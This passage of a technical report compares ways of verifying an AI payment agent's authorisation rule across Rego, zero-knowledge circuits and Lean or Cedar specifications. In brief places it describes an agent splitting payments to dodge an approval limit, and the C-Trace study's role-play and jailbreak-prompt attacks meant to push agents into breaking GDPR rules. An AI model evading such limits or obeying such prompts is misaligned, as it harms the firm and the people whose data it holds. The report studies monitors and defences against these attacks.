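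Even with all of this in place, the record may be wrong. If a clerk approves a fraudulent supplier, r is truthfully 1 and the proof succeeds. If Cilla Ugarte and colleagues had attached a zero-knowledge proof to their gender ratio of 0.818, it would have shown only that the ratio was calculated correctly from the mislabelled groups.

### When the witness code and the constraints disagree

A circuit contains two versions of the same rule, because the programmer has to write both the code that calculates the witness and the constraints that the proof covers. In Circom, a popular language for writing circuits, the forgotten link between s and the amount could look like this:

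```circom
s <-- (a <= 10000) ? 1 : 0;
s * (s - 1) === 0;
```

The arrow `<--` calculates a value without constraining it, and `===` adds a constraint. The second line checks only that s is 0 or 1, so it doesn't verify the first line's calculation. Circom's `<==` operator calculates and constrains a value in one step, but it works only with sums and products, so it can't express the comparison.

Stephens and colleagues describe a subtler case, based on a bug in a real project, in which a program divides a number to calculate a reward. A similar mistake could occur if the payment circuit converted cents to whole euros:

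```circom
euros <-- cents \ 100;
euros * 100 === cents;
```

The backslash means division that discards the remainder. For 99.50 euros, the code calculates 99, but the constraint fails because 99 × 100 is not 9,950, so an honest firm could never get a proof for this payment. The field contains one number that gives 9,950 when multiplied by 100, just as 7 is half of 1 when p = 13, but this number is enormous. A dishonest prover could claim such a number as the reward in the reward program, but the payment circuit's range check on the amount would reject it.

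Many older tools look for constraints that allow several outputs for the same input. They miss this bug because the code and the constraint each allow exactly one value, but the two values differ.

### ZEQUAL

Stephens and colleagues built ZEQUAL to compare a circuit's witness code directly with its constraints. It makes two copies of each calculated variable, one for each version, and combines both versions into a single program. If both copies come from the same expression, ZEQUAL treats them as equal. For the rest, an automatic solver tries to prove that the outputs must match. Loops are harder because ZEQUAL has to find a statement about the two copies that stays true after every round. It checks templates, which are circuits whose size is not yet fixed, so one successful proof covers every size.

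The researchers ran it on 464 templates from 16 popular Circom projects.

| Result | Templates |
|---|---|
| Proved consistent | 306 |
| Possible inconsistency | 116 |
| No answer within ten minutes, or "unknown" | 42 |

A manual check of the 116 warnings found 26 real bugs and 90 false alarms, mostly caused by ZEQUAL's statements about loops being too weak. The first run assumed that any component a template used was correct, and a second run without that assumption found 20 more faulty templates. Of the 46 faulty templates, 41 allowed more than one output for the same input. The other five gave a single output but didn't check their inputs properly, so tools that only look for multiple outputs would have missed them.

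Both figures matter to a firm that wants to rely on circuits, because popular, public code contained dozens of faults and about three-quarters of the warnings still wasted reviewers' time. All three researchers work for Veridise, which sells verification services, although the projects they tested are public.

They also cite a survey for the claim that such inconsistencies cause over 95 per cent of known vulnerabilities in zero-knowledge systems. According to Veridise's *ZK Circuit Equivalence Checking*, the same survey covers 141 vulnerabilities, of which 99 were in circuits. Those 99 are 70 per cent of the total, so the 95 per cent may be a share of the circuit bugs alone. Veridise attributes 34 of the 99 to incorrect translation of a program's logic into constraints, the largest single cause.

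### LLEQ

Veridise's post announces LLEQ, an open-source checker released in August 2026 with funding from the Ethereum Foundation. ZEQUAL works directly on Circom, while LLEQ works on LLZK, a common format that other circuit languages can be translated into. LLEQ can check Circom circuits now, and support for Noir, another circuit language, is in progress. It returns "ok", "counterexample" or "unknown".

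LLEQ also sets a stricter standard than ZEQUAL, which requires the outputs to match. LLEQ requires the constraints to accept exactly the witness that the code produces, including every intermediate value. It should therefore reject the original payment circuit even with the range check on the amount added. For 500 euros with human approval, the code sets s to 1, but the constraints also accept s = 0. The payment is permitted in both cases, so this counterexample would be harmless unless the firm also wanted to prove refusals. The additional equation that fixes the value of s for small amounts would remove the counterexample.

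An "ok" from LLEQ applies only to the LLZK version of a circuit, so a mistake in the translation from Circom would go unnoticed. A counterexample can be a false alarm, but only if the circuit contains loops. LLEQ doesn't yet support lookup tables, and it returned "unknown" on a correct circuit for adding points on an elliptic curve because its solver couldn't find the necessary identities. Veridise doesn't report results on a large set of circuits, so ZEQUAL's trial is better evidence of how well this kind of checking works.

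Agreement between code and constraints doesn't show that either is right. If the programmer writes "less than" instead of "at most" in both, the checker finds no mismatch. The code and the constraints also both count a payment of −5 euros as within the limit, because Circom's comparisons treat the upper half of the field as negative numbers. LLEQ might still reveal this problem through −7,000, which the code counts as within the limit but the 14-bit check rejects. Finding errors that both versions share requires a proof that the circuit meets a separate formal specification.

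### Zero-knowledge virtual machines

A firm can avoid writing a circuit for the payment rule by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. Its constraints describe a general-purpose processor, so specialists can write them once and reuse them for every program. *zk-X509* (2026) explains that one such machine, SP1, compiles programs written in the common language Rust into standard processor instructions. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) says a main advantage of zkVMs is that developers can use existing programs with minimal changes.

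Microsoft's regorus, which runs Rego policies, is written in Rust, so the firm could in principle run it inside a zkVM and prove the decision of its original Rego file without maintaining a second version of the rule. Any mistakes in the policy would carry over into the proof. For example, if regorus permits a null amount because null ranks below 10,000, the zkVM will prove that the policy permitted it.

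*Prezta* (Wei, Ameer and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to controlling access to industrial equipment. A technician's computer evaluates the access policy inside the RISC Zero zkVM and sends the proof to the device, which may be too weak to run the policy itself. The program also checks a signed statement of the technician's identity and role, so the prover can't invent these inputs. A zkVM can be useful for its short, checkable proofs even if, as in Prezta, there is no attempt to hide anything from the device.

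Prezta still has a translation step, in which a compiler turns policies written in XACML, an older policy language, into Rust. The compiler handled 323 of the 389 cases in the XACML standard's test suite. A firm would have to rewrite any policies that use features the compiler doesn't support, and it would still have to trust the compiler to translate the rest correctly.

This convenience makes proving slow. Prezta's first version took about 20 minutes per proof. Faster handling of signatures, text patterns and identity tokens cut this to around 28 seconds for most policies, and checking the signature still takes up most of that time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) reports an average of 38.74 seconds over 166 SP1 proofs for an autonomous agent's identity, even with a graphics processor.

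| System | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Policy compliance | 2.79 s | not given | Simulated |
| Gopalakrishna's gateway | One 32-bit range | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | Measured |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's prototype | Identity, plan and policy | 352 ms | 309 ms | Measured, with start-up |
| Prezta | Access policy and signed identity | about 28 s | tens of ms | Measured |

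The systems prove different things on different computers, so only large differences in proving time are meaningful. At 28 seconds each, proofs for 300 supplier payments a day would occupy one desktop computer for about two hours and twenty minutes, which a firm could easily run overnight. A 28-second delay would be unacceptable for card payments in a shop. A small circuit is probably the better choice for a simple rule that rarely changes and has to run often, while a zkVM suits longer policies that change every few months.

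The constraints in zero-knowledge virtual machines can also be wrong. Veridise uses another of its tools, Picus, to check whether the circuits of SP1 and RISC Zero allow more than one output for the same input. These circuits get more scrutiny than a payment rule one programmer wrote for one firm, but a fault in them could affect every program that relies on them.

Proving that a language model ran correctly takes much more work than proving a payment rule. Gopalakrishna gives a proving time of about 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model and calls this far too slow for agents. That may already be out of date, since *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a newer system, Attestable, with a reported speed of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one high-end graphics processor. Such a proof certifies that a particular model produced a particular output from a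 given input, so it would still be valid if the payment agent had acted on a forged invoice.

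## Formal specifications and the testing of policy engines against them

A formal specification can reveal mistakes that a circuit's code and constraints share. Unlike a readable Rego or Cedar policy, it also allows proofs that cover every possible request. If payments above 10,000 euros need human approval, a tester who tries 10,000 and 10,001 euros would miss a leftover line of code that lets through exactly 77,777 euros without it. An attempt to prove that no payment above the limit goes through without approval would fail because of that line.

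### Four ways to write a specification

An executable model in Lean is a small program that calculates the correct decision. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. The same code can therefore produce decisions and have theorems proved about it.

TLA+ describes a system as a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to the next. In a payment system, a state could contain the day's total and the approvals on record, and the actions could be "approve" and "pay". A model checker then searches the states the system can reach for one that breaks a rule.

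A temporal-logic formula restricts the order of events in a log. For example, VIGIL's rule requires an approval before any payment above the limit. The formula doesn't describe how the gateway reaches its decisions, so the firm could apply it to the log of any gateway.

A query to an SMT solver asks for an input that breaks a property. To check that no unapproved recipient gets paid, the firm asks for values that make both of these true:

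permit(amount, recipient_approved, human_approval) = true
recipient_approved = false

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such payment exists. The firm can also use the solver to find a request on which two versions of the rule differ. For "at most 10,000" and "less than 10,000", the solver would return a payment of exactly 10,000 euros.

### The payment rule in Lean

Here is the payment rule with two theorems about it. `Nat` means a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and `Bool` means true or false.

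```lean
structure Request where
  amount : Nat
  recipientApproved : Bool
  humanApproval : Bool

def permit (r : Request) : Bool :=
  r.recipientApproved && (decide (r.amount ≤ 10000) || r.humanApproval)

theorem no_unapproved_recipient (r : Request)
    (h : r.recipientApproved = false) : permit r = false := by
  simp [permit, h]

theorem approval_never_hurts (r : Request)
    (h : permit r = true) :
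    permit { r with humanApproval := true } = true := by
  simp_all [permit]
```

The first theorem is that the rule refuses every transfer to an unapproved recipient. The second is that adding a human approval never turns a permission into a refusal. The proofs are short commands that simplify the formula, but the second theorem is also easy to check by hand. If the rule permitted the payment before the human approval was added, the recipient must be approved. With human approval, the part in brackets is true whatever the amount, so the rule still permits the payment.

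The theorems catch some wrong rules and miss others.

| Wrong rule | No unapproved recipient | Approval never hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval overrides everything | fails | holds |
| "Either … or" means exactly one of the two | holds | fails |
| The limit is 50,000 euros | holds | holds |
| "At most" becomes "less than" | holds | holds |
| The rule refuses every payment | holds | holds |

A third theorem could state that the rule permits a payment to an approved recipient without human approval if and only if the amount is at most 10,000. That would catch the last three mistakes. If the firm keeps adding theorems, they eventually determine every decision, and the list becomes a second copy of the rule. A second copy can still be useful if a different person writes it.

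Making the amount a natural number keeps the specification short, but it excludes the requests that caused most of the trouble in Rego. In the Lean version, an amount can't be null, negative, missing or 10,000.60. The theorems therefore don't distinguish the "allow if" policy from the "allow unless denied" policy, which differ only on incomplete requests. Other software has to turn the incoming JSON into a `Request` and reject anything that doesn't fit.

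Subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 10,000 − 50,000 is 0, and the condition "10,000 minus the amount is at least 0" holds for every payment. Lean would accept a definition with this condition, but the third theorem would be impossible to prove.

### Cedar's model and theorems

Cedar's developers wrote the core of their policy engine twice, once in Lean for proofs and once in Rust for everyday use. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) call this method verification-guided development in *How We Built Cedar*. The Lean model covers the evaluator, which works out whether a policy applies to a request; the authoriser, which combines the results into a decision; and the validator, which checks policies against a schema.

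The developers proved seven theorems about the model:

- If any `forbid` policy applies, Cedar refuses the request.
- If no `permit` policy applies, Cedar refuses the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some `permit` policy applied.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- Cedar can skip policies that are irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with text.
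- Cedar's functions always finish.

The default-deny theorem and the one after it express the same fact in opposite directions, since every request is either allowed or refused. The validator theorem was the hardest to prove.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust code | Rust tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authoriser | 897 | 347 | 4,877 | 7,061 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 | 9,798 |
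| Parser (reads the policy text) | none | none | 4,114 | 3,599 |

The figures are lines of code. Disselkoen and colleagues describe the models as an order of magnitude smaller than the Rust code. That is true of the validator, but the Rust evaluator and authoriser are only about five times as long as their model. The model is short enough for a person to read, and Lean checks all the proofs in about three minutes. The median decision took 6 microseconds in the Lean model and 10 in the Rust code.

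### Differential random testing

The theorems apply to the Lean model, but customers run the Rust code, so the developers use differential random testing to check whether the two agree. A program generates a policy, some data and a request, and runs both versions on them. If the decisions differ, at least one version is wrong. The developers run these tests every day for six hours per test target, which usually produces millions of inputs.

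The generator creates a schema first, then data that fits it, then policies and requests that use the data. If the inputs were completely random, most policies would refer to data that doesn't exist, and the tests would cover little except the error messages. Even with this method, 35.5 per cent of the conditions it generated were just the constant `true` or `false`. A newer generator lowered this to 9.7 per cent.

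The payment rule has a similar problem. Only a payment of exactly 10,000 euros reveals the difference between "at most" and "less than", and a million tests using whole amounts picked at random from one to a billion euros would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. A generator that favoured amounts near the limit would be much more likely to test it.

The developers also tested properties of the Rust code alone, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. The totals from the published bug lists are as follows.

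| Method | Bugs found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the Lean model and proofs | 4 | Validator |
| Comparing Lean with Rust | 10 | 6 in the authoriser tests, 4 in the validator tests |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | 6 in the parser tests, 2 in the formatter tests, 3 in the validator tests |

One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean requires a proof that each function finishes, and the developers found the bug while writing that proof. Random testing had almost no chance of producing an input that triggers it.

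The comparison also exposed mistakes in the specification. The Lean model wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. In another case, the two versions measured the length of text differently. The letter "é" is one character but usually takes two bytes, and neither count is obviously right. The developers removed the feature before release because they decided it would confuse users more than help them.

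Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their testing missed, including the endless loop. Most were in code the tests didn't cover, such as the handling of malformed policies. But one was in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that checks whether something belongs to a group. A firm could use `in` to check whether a recipient is on its list of approved suppliers, so a fault there could affect payments directly. The Lean model included this operator, but the generator never produced an input that revealed the fault.

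*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) objects to this reliance on sampling and proposes generating C enforcement code from the specification, so that a proof replaces the comparison tests. Disselkoen and colleagues had considered running C code generated from Lean but rejected the idea because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and someone investigating a failure would have to trace machine-written C back to its source. Generated code seems more attractive for a small rule that rarely changes, such as the payment rule, than for a language that gains new features every year.

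Since 2024, Cedar's developers have added dates and durations, tags, and types with a fixed list of members. Adding dates and durations to the Lean model and proofs took 26 days, partly because the written proposal was ambiguous. Cedar has joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source projects. Langdon, who manages the Cedar team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), writes that Cedar's governance is changing.

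### How policy analysis can go wrong

Cedar's theorems hold for every set of policies, including bad ones, so a firm needs an analysis tool to check a particular policy. AWS has released an open-source one for Cedar that uses an SMT solver. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows the tool comparing two versions of a policy for a photo-sharing site. The original let owners see all their photos and other people see public ones. A programmer split the policy into parts and added a `forbid` for private photos. The tool reported the new version as "less permissive", because the `forbid` also locked owners out of their own private photos. The payment rule could fail in the same way if someone added a `forbid` on all amounts above 10,000 euros, because it would override the human approvals.

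An analysis tool is sound if it never confirms a property that the policy lacks, and complete if it never reports a violation that can't happen. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that small mistakes in translating policies into formulas can break either guarantee without any visible sign. For example, if the translation treated a missing field as false when Cedar treats it as an error, the solver would correctly analyze a formula that doesn't match the policy.

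SymCert is a set of components, written and verified in Lean, for building analyses of Cedar policies. An analysis that checks whether a policy refuses everything works like this:

1. A compiler turns each policy into a formula in which the request is unknown.
2. An authoriser combines the formulas according to Cedar's rules for `permit` and `forbid`.
3. An enforcer adds conditions that exclude impossible data, such as a group that contains itself.
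4. An SMT solver looks for a request that the policies allow.
5. If it finds one, an extractor turns the answer into a concrete request with its data.

The last step is complicated because the enforcer applies its conditions only to the groups and other items that the policies can reach, to keep the solver's work manageable. In Torlak's example, the solver made an unreachable category its own ancestor. The extractor repairs this by keeping the solver's answer for the reachable items and removing all ancestors from the rest. Torlak proves that the repaired example still violates the property.

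An early attempt to prove the compiler correct took about 8,000 lines in another verification language, covered only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. SymCert instead splits the proof into two simpler properties. The first is that the compiler gives the same result as Cedar when all values are known. The second is that compiling with unknown values and then filling them in gives the same result as filling them in before compiling. For the payment rule, the compiler turns "amount ≤ 10,000" into a formula, and entering 10,001 makes the formula false. Compiling "10,001 ≤ 10,000" directly also gives false, which is Cedar's answer. Once Torlak had proved both properties, the proof of the main theorem took four lines.

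The whole project took 158 hours of modelling and 505 hours of proof work. Most of that work is reusable, since five analyses for an AWS service took one more working day. A demonstration tool tried on eight example applications found possible mistakes in three, such as policies made redundant by others.

SymCert doesn't verify the solver. *Peregrine* (2026) describes a verified tool for network software that also leaves its solver, Z3, unverified, on the grounds that bugs are more likely in a new translation than in a widely used solver. Torlak's proofs also don't cover the analysis service that AWS runs, because it uses a Rust rewrite of SymCert, which developers test daily against the Lean version. AWS claims that the proofs ensure results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production", though for the Rust engine that match also depends on random testing.

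Google released a comparable verifier in August 2026 for its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example similar to the payment rule. The policy should refuse any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, but an earlier line lets privileged software into production regardless. The verifier returns a request that the policy wrongly allows.

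The verifier reports "inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a function it can't interpret. It also limits how deeply it examines nested data, so a "verified" result for such data probably holds only up to that depth, despite Google's promise of certainty over infinitely many inputs. The announcement doesn't mention a proof that the translation from CEL is correct, and translation is the part SymCert verifies.

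### MongoDB's late specification

Cedar's developers wrote the model and the production code to match each other. In 2020, engineers at the database company MongoDB tried to check existing code against TLA+ specifications. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes one failure and one success.

Davis and a colleague began with the MongoDB server and a specification of how a group of servers agrees on which data is safely stored. They recorded what the servers did during about 300 hand-written tests and one randomised test, then used the model checker to test whether the specification allowed each recording. This method, called trace-checking, failed every time.

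The server does many things at once, and it took the engineers a month to find a way to record all the relevant values at one moment. A second problem was that the specification treated a change of leader as a single step, while in the real system the old leader steps down before the new one steps up. The specification's author had simplified this detail because it didn't matter for the specification's original purpose. The engineers tried to hide the difference with a script, but it never worked, and they gave up after ten weeks.

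A payment gateway could easily run into the same problem. Suppose its specification had a single action called "approve and pay", but managers approved payments at nine o'clock and the gateway sent them at ten. No recording would match the specification, even though the software might be working correctly.

The success involved a mobile product that MongoDB has since withdrawn. When two people edited the same list offline, 21 rules determined how to merge their changes. MongoDB had implemented these rules in C++ and had just rewritten the server's copy in Go, so the two copies could disagree. Davis's colleague Max Hirschhorn translated the C++ rules into TLA+ in two weeks. The model checker crashed on one combination of edits, which revealed an endless loop in the C++ code.

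Hirschhorn then had the model checker list every possible sequence of events when three participants each make one edit to a list of three items. There were 4,913, and a program turned each into a test. These tests exercised every branch of the merging code, compared with 21 per cent for the hand-written tests and 92 per cent for millions of runs with random inputs. The generated tests did not cover longer lists or second edits.

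Davis concludes that his team should have written the specification just before the code, with trace-checking in mind, and changed the two together. But the merging rules show that a late specification can work if it follows the code closely. Davis also cites a team that started with an existing C++ system, spent months making the code and its specification match, and found bugs in the process.

A specification that follows the code too closely may copy its mistakes. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) modelled the engine that decides who may use AWS resources, keeping the model close enough to the code to match the two line by line. To reduce the risk of copied mistakes, they also wrote a separate program based on the public documentation and tested the engine against both. The unusual cases they found led AWS to correct the documentation.

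### A correct engine with the wrong rule

Most of this work answers one of three questions, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others.

| Question | A failure that the payment firm could suffer |
|---|---|
| Does the engine implement its language? | A fault in `in` lets the agent pay a supplier who isn't on the approved list |
| Does the policy have the desired property? | The engine works, but someone typed 50,000 as the limit |
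| Is the property the right one? | The policy refuses every large payment without approval, and the agent splits the payment |

Proving that OPA implements Rego without error would not fix the original payment policy. If Rego ranks null below every number, as its documentation suggests, an error-free engine would still permit a null amount, because the mistake is in the policy.

Cedar has a similar problem with errors, because it leaves any policy that causes one out of the decision. Suppose the finance department forbids payments to suppliers under investigation, and the gateway omits the field that records investigations. The `forbid` policy causes an error, so Cedar ignores the policy and the payment goes through. This violates none of the seven theorems, since the one about `forbid` covers only policies that apply. The validator can't prevent this if the schema marks the field as required,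 because it assumes that requests match the schema.

The Cedar version of the payment rule also permits a payment of −5 euros to an approved recipient, because Cedar's numbers can be negative. An analysis tool would find this at once, but only if someone used it to check whether the policy permits any amount below zero.

Choosing the property takes knowledge of the business. A firm might want an approval to block a payment when the manager who gave it owns the supplier. A proof of "approval never hurts" would then show that the rule lacks a safeguard the firm needs. CNCF TAG Security's *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations* uses "verification" for checking that a policy does what its author intended and "validation" for checking that the intention was sound. In its example, a verified policy restricts access to stored data, but the data's owner then publishes the access key.

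A property that rules out split payments has to cover sequences of requests. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for AI agents that keeps track of earlier events. The user supplies the policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state. The verifier tries to prove that no sequence of any length leads to the bad state, or to find one that does before it reaches its search limit. For the payment agent, the bad state could be more than 10,000 euros paid to one recipient in a day without human approval. The original rule would let the agent reach that state with two payments, one of 10,000 euros and one of 1 euro.

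CNCF TAG Security leaves open whether verifying the policy is enough or whether the engine must be verified first. A firm with limited time should probably start with its own policy. Thousands of other organisations use the same engine and may report its faults, but nobody else will notice an error in the firm's policy, such as a wrong payment limit.

### Formal tools for Rego

Rego has no publicly known equivalent to Cedar's combination of a machine-checked model, proofs and verified analysis. It relies mainly on testing. Microsoft checks regorus, its separate Rego engine, by running OPA's test suite and comparing the results with the expected outputs. Regorus passes all the core language tests, but 24 groups of tests don't fully pass because it lacks some built-in functions. The passing tests are good evidence that the two engines agree on those cases, but they can't reveal mistakes in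 the expected outputs or prove anything about other policies.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) applies a similar standard to automatically written Rego. It counts a policy as correct if OPA accepts it, it passes a style check, and it gives the right answer on test requests that should be allowed and others that should be refused. A payment policy with a limit of 50,000 euros could pass tests at 500 and 100,000 euros even if that limit were wrong.

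The language is part of the reason. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that an SMT solver could, in principle, always decide questions about its policies, and they write that no earlier authorisation language had an SMT translation that was decidable, sound and complete. A translation of Rego would have to handle undefined values, comparisons between different types, nested data of any shape and a large library of built-in functions.

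For a policy as small as the payment rule, a programmer could write the translation by hand. The result would depend on how she represented the amount. If she made it a natural number, the solver would confirm that every payment without human approval is at most 10,000 euros. If she allowed it to be missing, null, a boolean, a string or a number, and used Rego's order for comparing them, the solver could return a null amount as a counterexample. The second translation is the useful one, but she would write it only if she already knew how Rego treats null, and she would have no proof that her translation was correct.

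## Checking one rule across policy, circuit and specification

A programmer who translates a Rego policy into formulas by hand has no proof that the translation is right, but can run the same payments through both and compare the decisions. Cedar's developers make this kind of comparison every day between their Lean model and their Rust engine. The payment firm can do the same with its Rego policy, arithmetic circuit and Lean specification.

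### The parts of a cross-target check

A cross-target check needs four things:

- an input domain, which is the exact set of requests it covers
- a translation of each request into the form that each target reads
- a verdict from each target
- a rule for what happens when the verdicts differ

If D is the input domain, eᵢ translates a request for target i, and Vᵢ is that target's verdict, the targets agree when

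V₁(e₁(x)) = V₂(e₂(x)) = V₃(e₃(x)) for every x in D

Any x in D that breaks this equation is a divergence.

Translating inputs into field elements can introduce errors of its own. In *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits*, Coglio, McCarthy and Smith (2023) require that two different inputs never become the same field elements, and they treat anything outside the translation's range as an error. Software that turned a null amount into 0 would break this requirement. The circuit would then evaluate a payment of 0, while Rego evaluated one of unknown size.

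OPA returns `true` or `false`, but a circuit permits a payment if *any* private values satisfy its constraints. The witness generator tries only one set of values, so the tester can't rely on it alone. In the payment circuit, s marks whether the amount is within the limit. Because s and the amount determine the bits, s is the prover's only free choice, and the tester can check whether either s = 0 or s = 1 works. She only has to evaluate 21 equations and doesn't need to generate a proof.

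A cross-check may need more verdicts than "permit" and "refuse". Ethereum's *ERC-8354*, a draft standard for proving that an agent's action complies with a secret policy, distinguishes four outcomes: the policy allowed the action, a rule prohibited it, no rule permitted it, or the software couldn't evaluate the policy. A check that records only "permit" or "refuse" would count two targets as agreeing even if one refused a payment because it was too large and the other refused because it couldn't read the amount.

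### Six payments

Every payment in the next table is to an approved recipient and has no human approval. The Rego policy is the original "allow if" version, which doesn't check that the amount is valid. The circuit is the version that doesn't restrict the range of the amount. In the specification, the amount is a natural number.

| Amount in euros | Rego policy | Circuit | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
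| 10,000 | permit | permit | permit |
| 10,001 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| −1 | permit | permit | outside the domain |
| −7,000 | permit | refuse | outside the domain |
| missing | refuse | no translation | outside the domain |
| null | probably permit | no translation | outside the domain |

The three versions agree on both sides of the limit, where a tester would normally look first. A payment of −1 euro passes both the Rego policy and the circuit, so comparing only those two would show no problem. Comparing them with the specification reveals the problem, but only if the check reports "outside the domain" as a result. A script that skipped any request it couldn't turn into a Lean `Request` would miss the last four rows.

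The Rego policy allows a payment of −7,000 euros, but the circuit rejects it. The circuit calculates 10,000 − (−7,000) = 17,000 and rejects the payment only because this result is too large for its 14-bit check.

When the amount is missing or null, the circuit's result depends on how the translation handles it. If the gateway substitutes 0, the circuit permits both payments. Its result then differs from Rego's for the missing amount and probably matches it for null, although neither request contains a number.

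These differences arise because nobody decided which amounts are valid, and a majority vote would be a poor way to settle them. For −1 euro, the only two verdicts are both "permit", so a vote would permit a negative amount. Editing the circuit to match Rego on −7,000 would remove a divergence but make the circuit worse.

### Fixing the input domain

Each team could repair its own version. The Rego programmer could require a positive number, and the cryptographer could restrict the amount to 32 bits. The versions would still differ on these payments to an approved recipient:

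| Request | Repaired Rego policy | Repaired circuit | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros, no human approval | refuse | permit | permit |
| 9,999.50 euros, no human approval | permit | no translation | outside the domain |
| 5 billion euros, with human approval | permit | refuse | permit |

The firm therefore has to choose one domain for all of them, for example whole numbers from 1 to 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number, with both yes-or-no facts present. The gateway rejects everything else before it requests a decision. Each target should enforce the same limits in case a request bypasses the gateway. The Rego policy needs an upper limit and a test for whole numbers. The circuit needs one more equation, a × w = 1, where the prover supplies w, because no value of w satisfies it when a is 0. In Lean, the bounds can be part of the type or a condition in each theorem.

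A firm that pays invoices for amounts such as 99.50 euros would do better to count in cents. The limit then becomes 1,000,000 in every version, and the circuit's 14-bit check has to grow to 20 bits. If someone changed the limit but not the number of bits, the circuit would reject small payments that lack human approval, and the first comparison at one euro would reveal the error.

### The check in a build pipeline

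The firm can run the comparison automatically whenever someone changes the policy, the circuit, the specification or the gateway's translation:

1. Record the version of every target, so that anyone can repeat the comparison.
2. Run a fixed list of boundary cases. Ten amounts would do to begin with: −1, 0, 1, 9,999.50, 10,000, 10,001, 4,294,967,295, 4,294,967,296, null and missing. With all four combinations of the yes-or-no facts, that makes 40 requests.
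3. Run generated cases, most of them near the limit and the edges of the domain, and save the random seed.
4. Run every input that caused a divergence in the past.
5. Block the release if any verdicts differ, until someone explains the difference and fixes its cause.

Many testing tools reduce a failing input to a simpler one before they report it. If the original Rego policy and the original circuit gave different results for a generated payment of −5,218,340 euros, such a tool might reduce the amount to −6,384, the negative amount closest to zero that the circuit refuses. A programmer could then recognise the 14-bit limit at once.

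The explanation in the last step should identify a faulty target, an ambiguity in the written rule, or an input that doesn't belong in the domain. A programmer can fix a coding error, but an ambiguity should go to the rule's owner, here the finance department, because any fix changes which payments the firm makes. The input is then added to the saved cases so that the same mistake can't return unnoticed.

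Mutation testing can also check the pipeline that compares the targets. Changing the operator in a copy of the circuit to "less than" should make the pipeline report a mismatch at 10,000 euros. If it reports nothing, it may be comparing one target with itself or treating a crash as a refusal.

A payment can't wait for an explanation in the same way. If the firm runs two targets on live requests and their decisions differ, the gateway should refuse the payment, send it to a manager and save the request for the pipeline.

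### One privacy policy in three languages

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) made a comparison much like this one in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*. Their system, C-Trace, monitors AI agents for violations of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They wrote the same policy in three forms: a Python program that blocks forbidden actions while the agent runs, a Rego policy that lets an auditor check a stored record with ordinary OPA, and a set of temporal-logic formulas that serves as the formal reference. A separate program, MonPoly, checks the formulas.

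The policy has four rules:

- The agent may not process personal data for a purpose that needs consent until the person has consented to that purpose.
- It may use data only for purposes that the operator has declared.
- A tool call may contain only the kinds of data that its purpose needs.
- Once a person has asked for erasure, the agent may not disclose that person's data.

Here the input is a whole conversation, which the system records as a sequence of messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. It labels each event with its purposes and the kinds of personal data it involves. In one example, a customer tells a shopping assistant that she agreed to marketing yesterday, and the assistant tries to send her a marketing email. Only the shop's consent form can create a consent event, and the record contains none, so the monitor blocks the email.

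Even the formal version of the erasure rule needed translating before it could run. Under this rule, after a person requests erasure, no later event may mention that person. A monitor that reads events as they arrive can't check future ones, so Kahani and colleagues rewrote the rule in terms of past events. An event now violates the rule if it mentions someone who requested erasure earlier.

The test conversations came from four agents, for shopping, airline service, medical records and opening bank accounts. Each of four kinds of attack was designed to make an agent break one of the rules, and the attacks came in two styles. In one, a program reworded a handful of requests with role play, urgency, legal language and similar devices. In the other, each conversation opened with a known attack prompt from a public collection and then named the tool to use.

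| Comparison | Attack conversations | Harmless conversations | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and temporal monitor | 4 agents × 4 attacks × 1 style × 20 = 320 | 4 × 20 = 80 | 400 of 400 |
| Python and Rego | 4 agents × 4 attacks × 2 styles × 20 = 640 | 4 × 20 = 80 | 720 of 720 |

The two versions counted as agreeing only if they flagged the same rule violations at the same events. Blocking the same conversation for different reasons would have counted as a mismatch.

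Kahani and colleagues write that all three versions agree on every trace, which is slightly more than their counts support. They never compared Rego with the temporal monitor directly. Both match Python, so they must agree on the monitor's 400 conversations if those were among Rego's 720, but the paper doesn't specify whether they were. At least 320 of the conversations checked with Rego were not checked with the temporal monitor.

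All three versions also depend on the same labels. In a separate experiment with perfect labels, the Python monitor stopped every violation and blocked no harmless conversation. When the researchers randomly removed 10 per cent of the labels for kinds of data, up to 12 per cent of the real violations in a category got through. When they removed half the labels, up to 60 per cent got through. If the software fails to label a date of birth as personal data, the Python program, the Rego policy and the formulas will all miss it, and the comparison will show that they agree.

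### What 400 agreements allow

Suppose two versions differ on a share d of the conversations that the generator can produce. If the conversations are independent, the chance of finding no divergence in 400 of them is (1 − d)⁴⁰⁰. The largest d that still leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of this is

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

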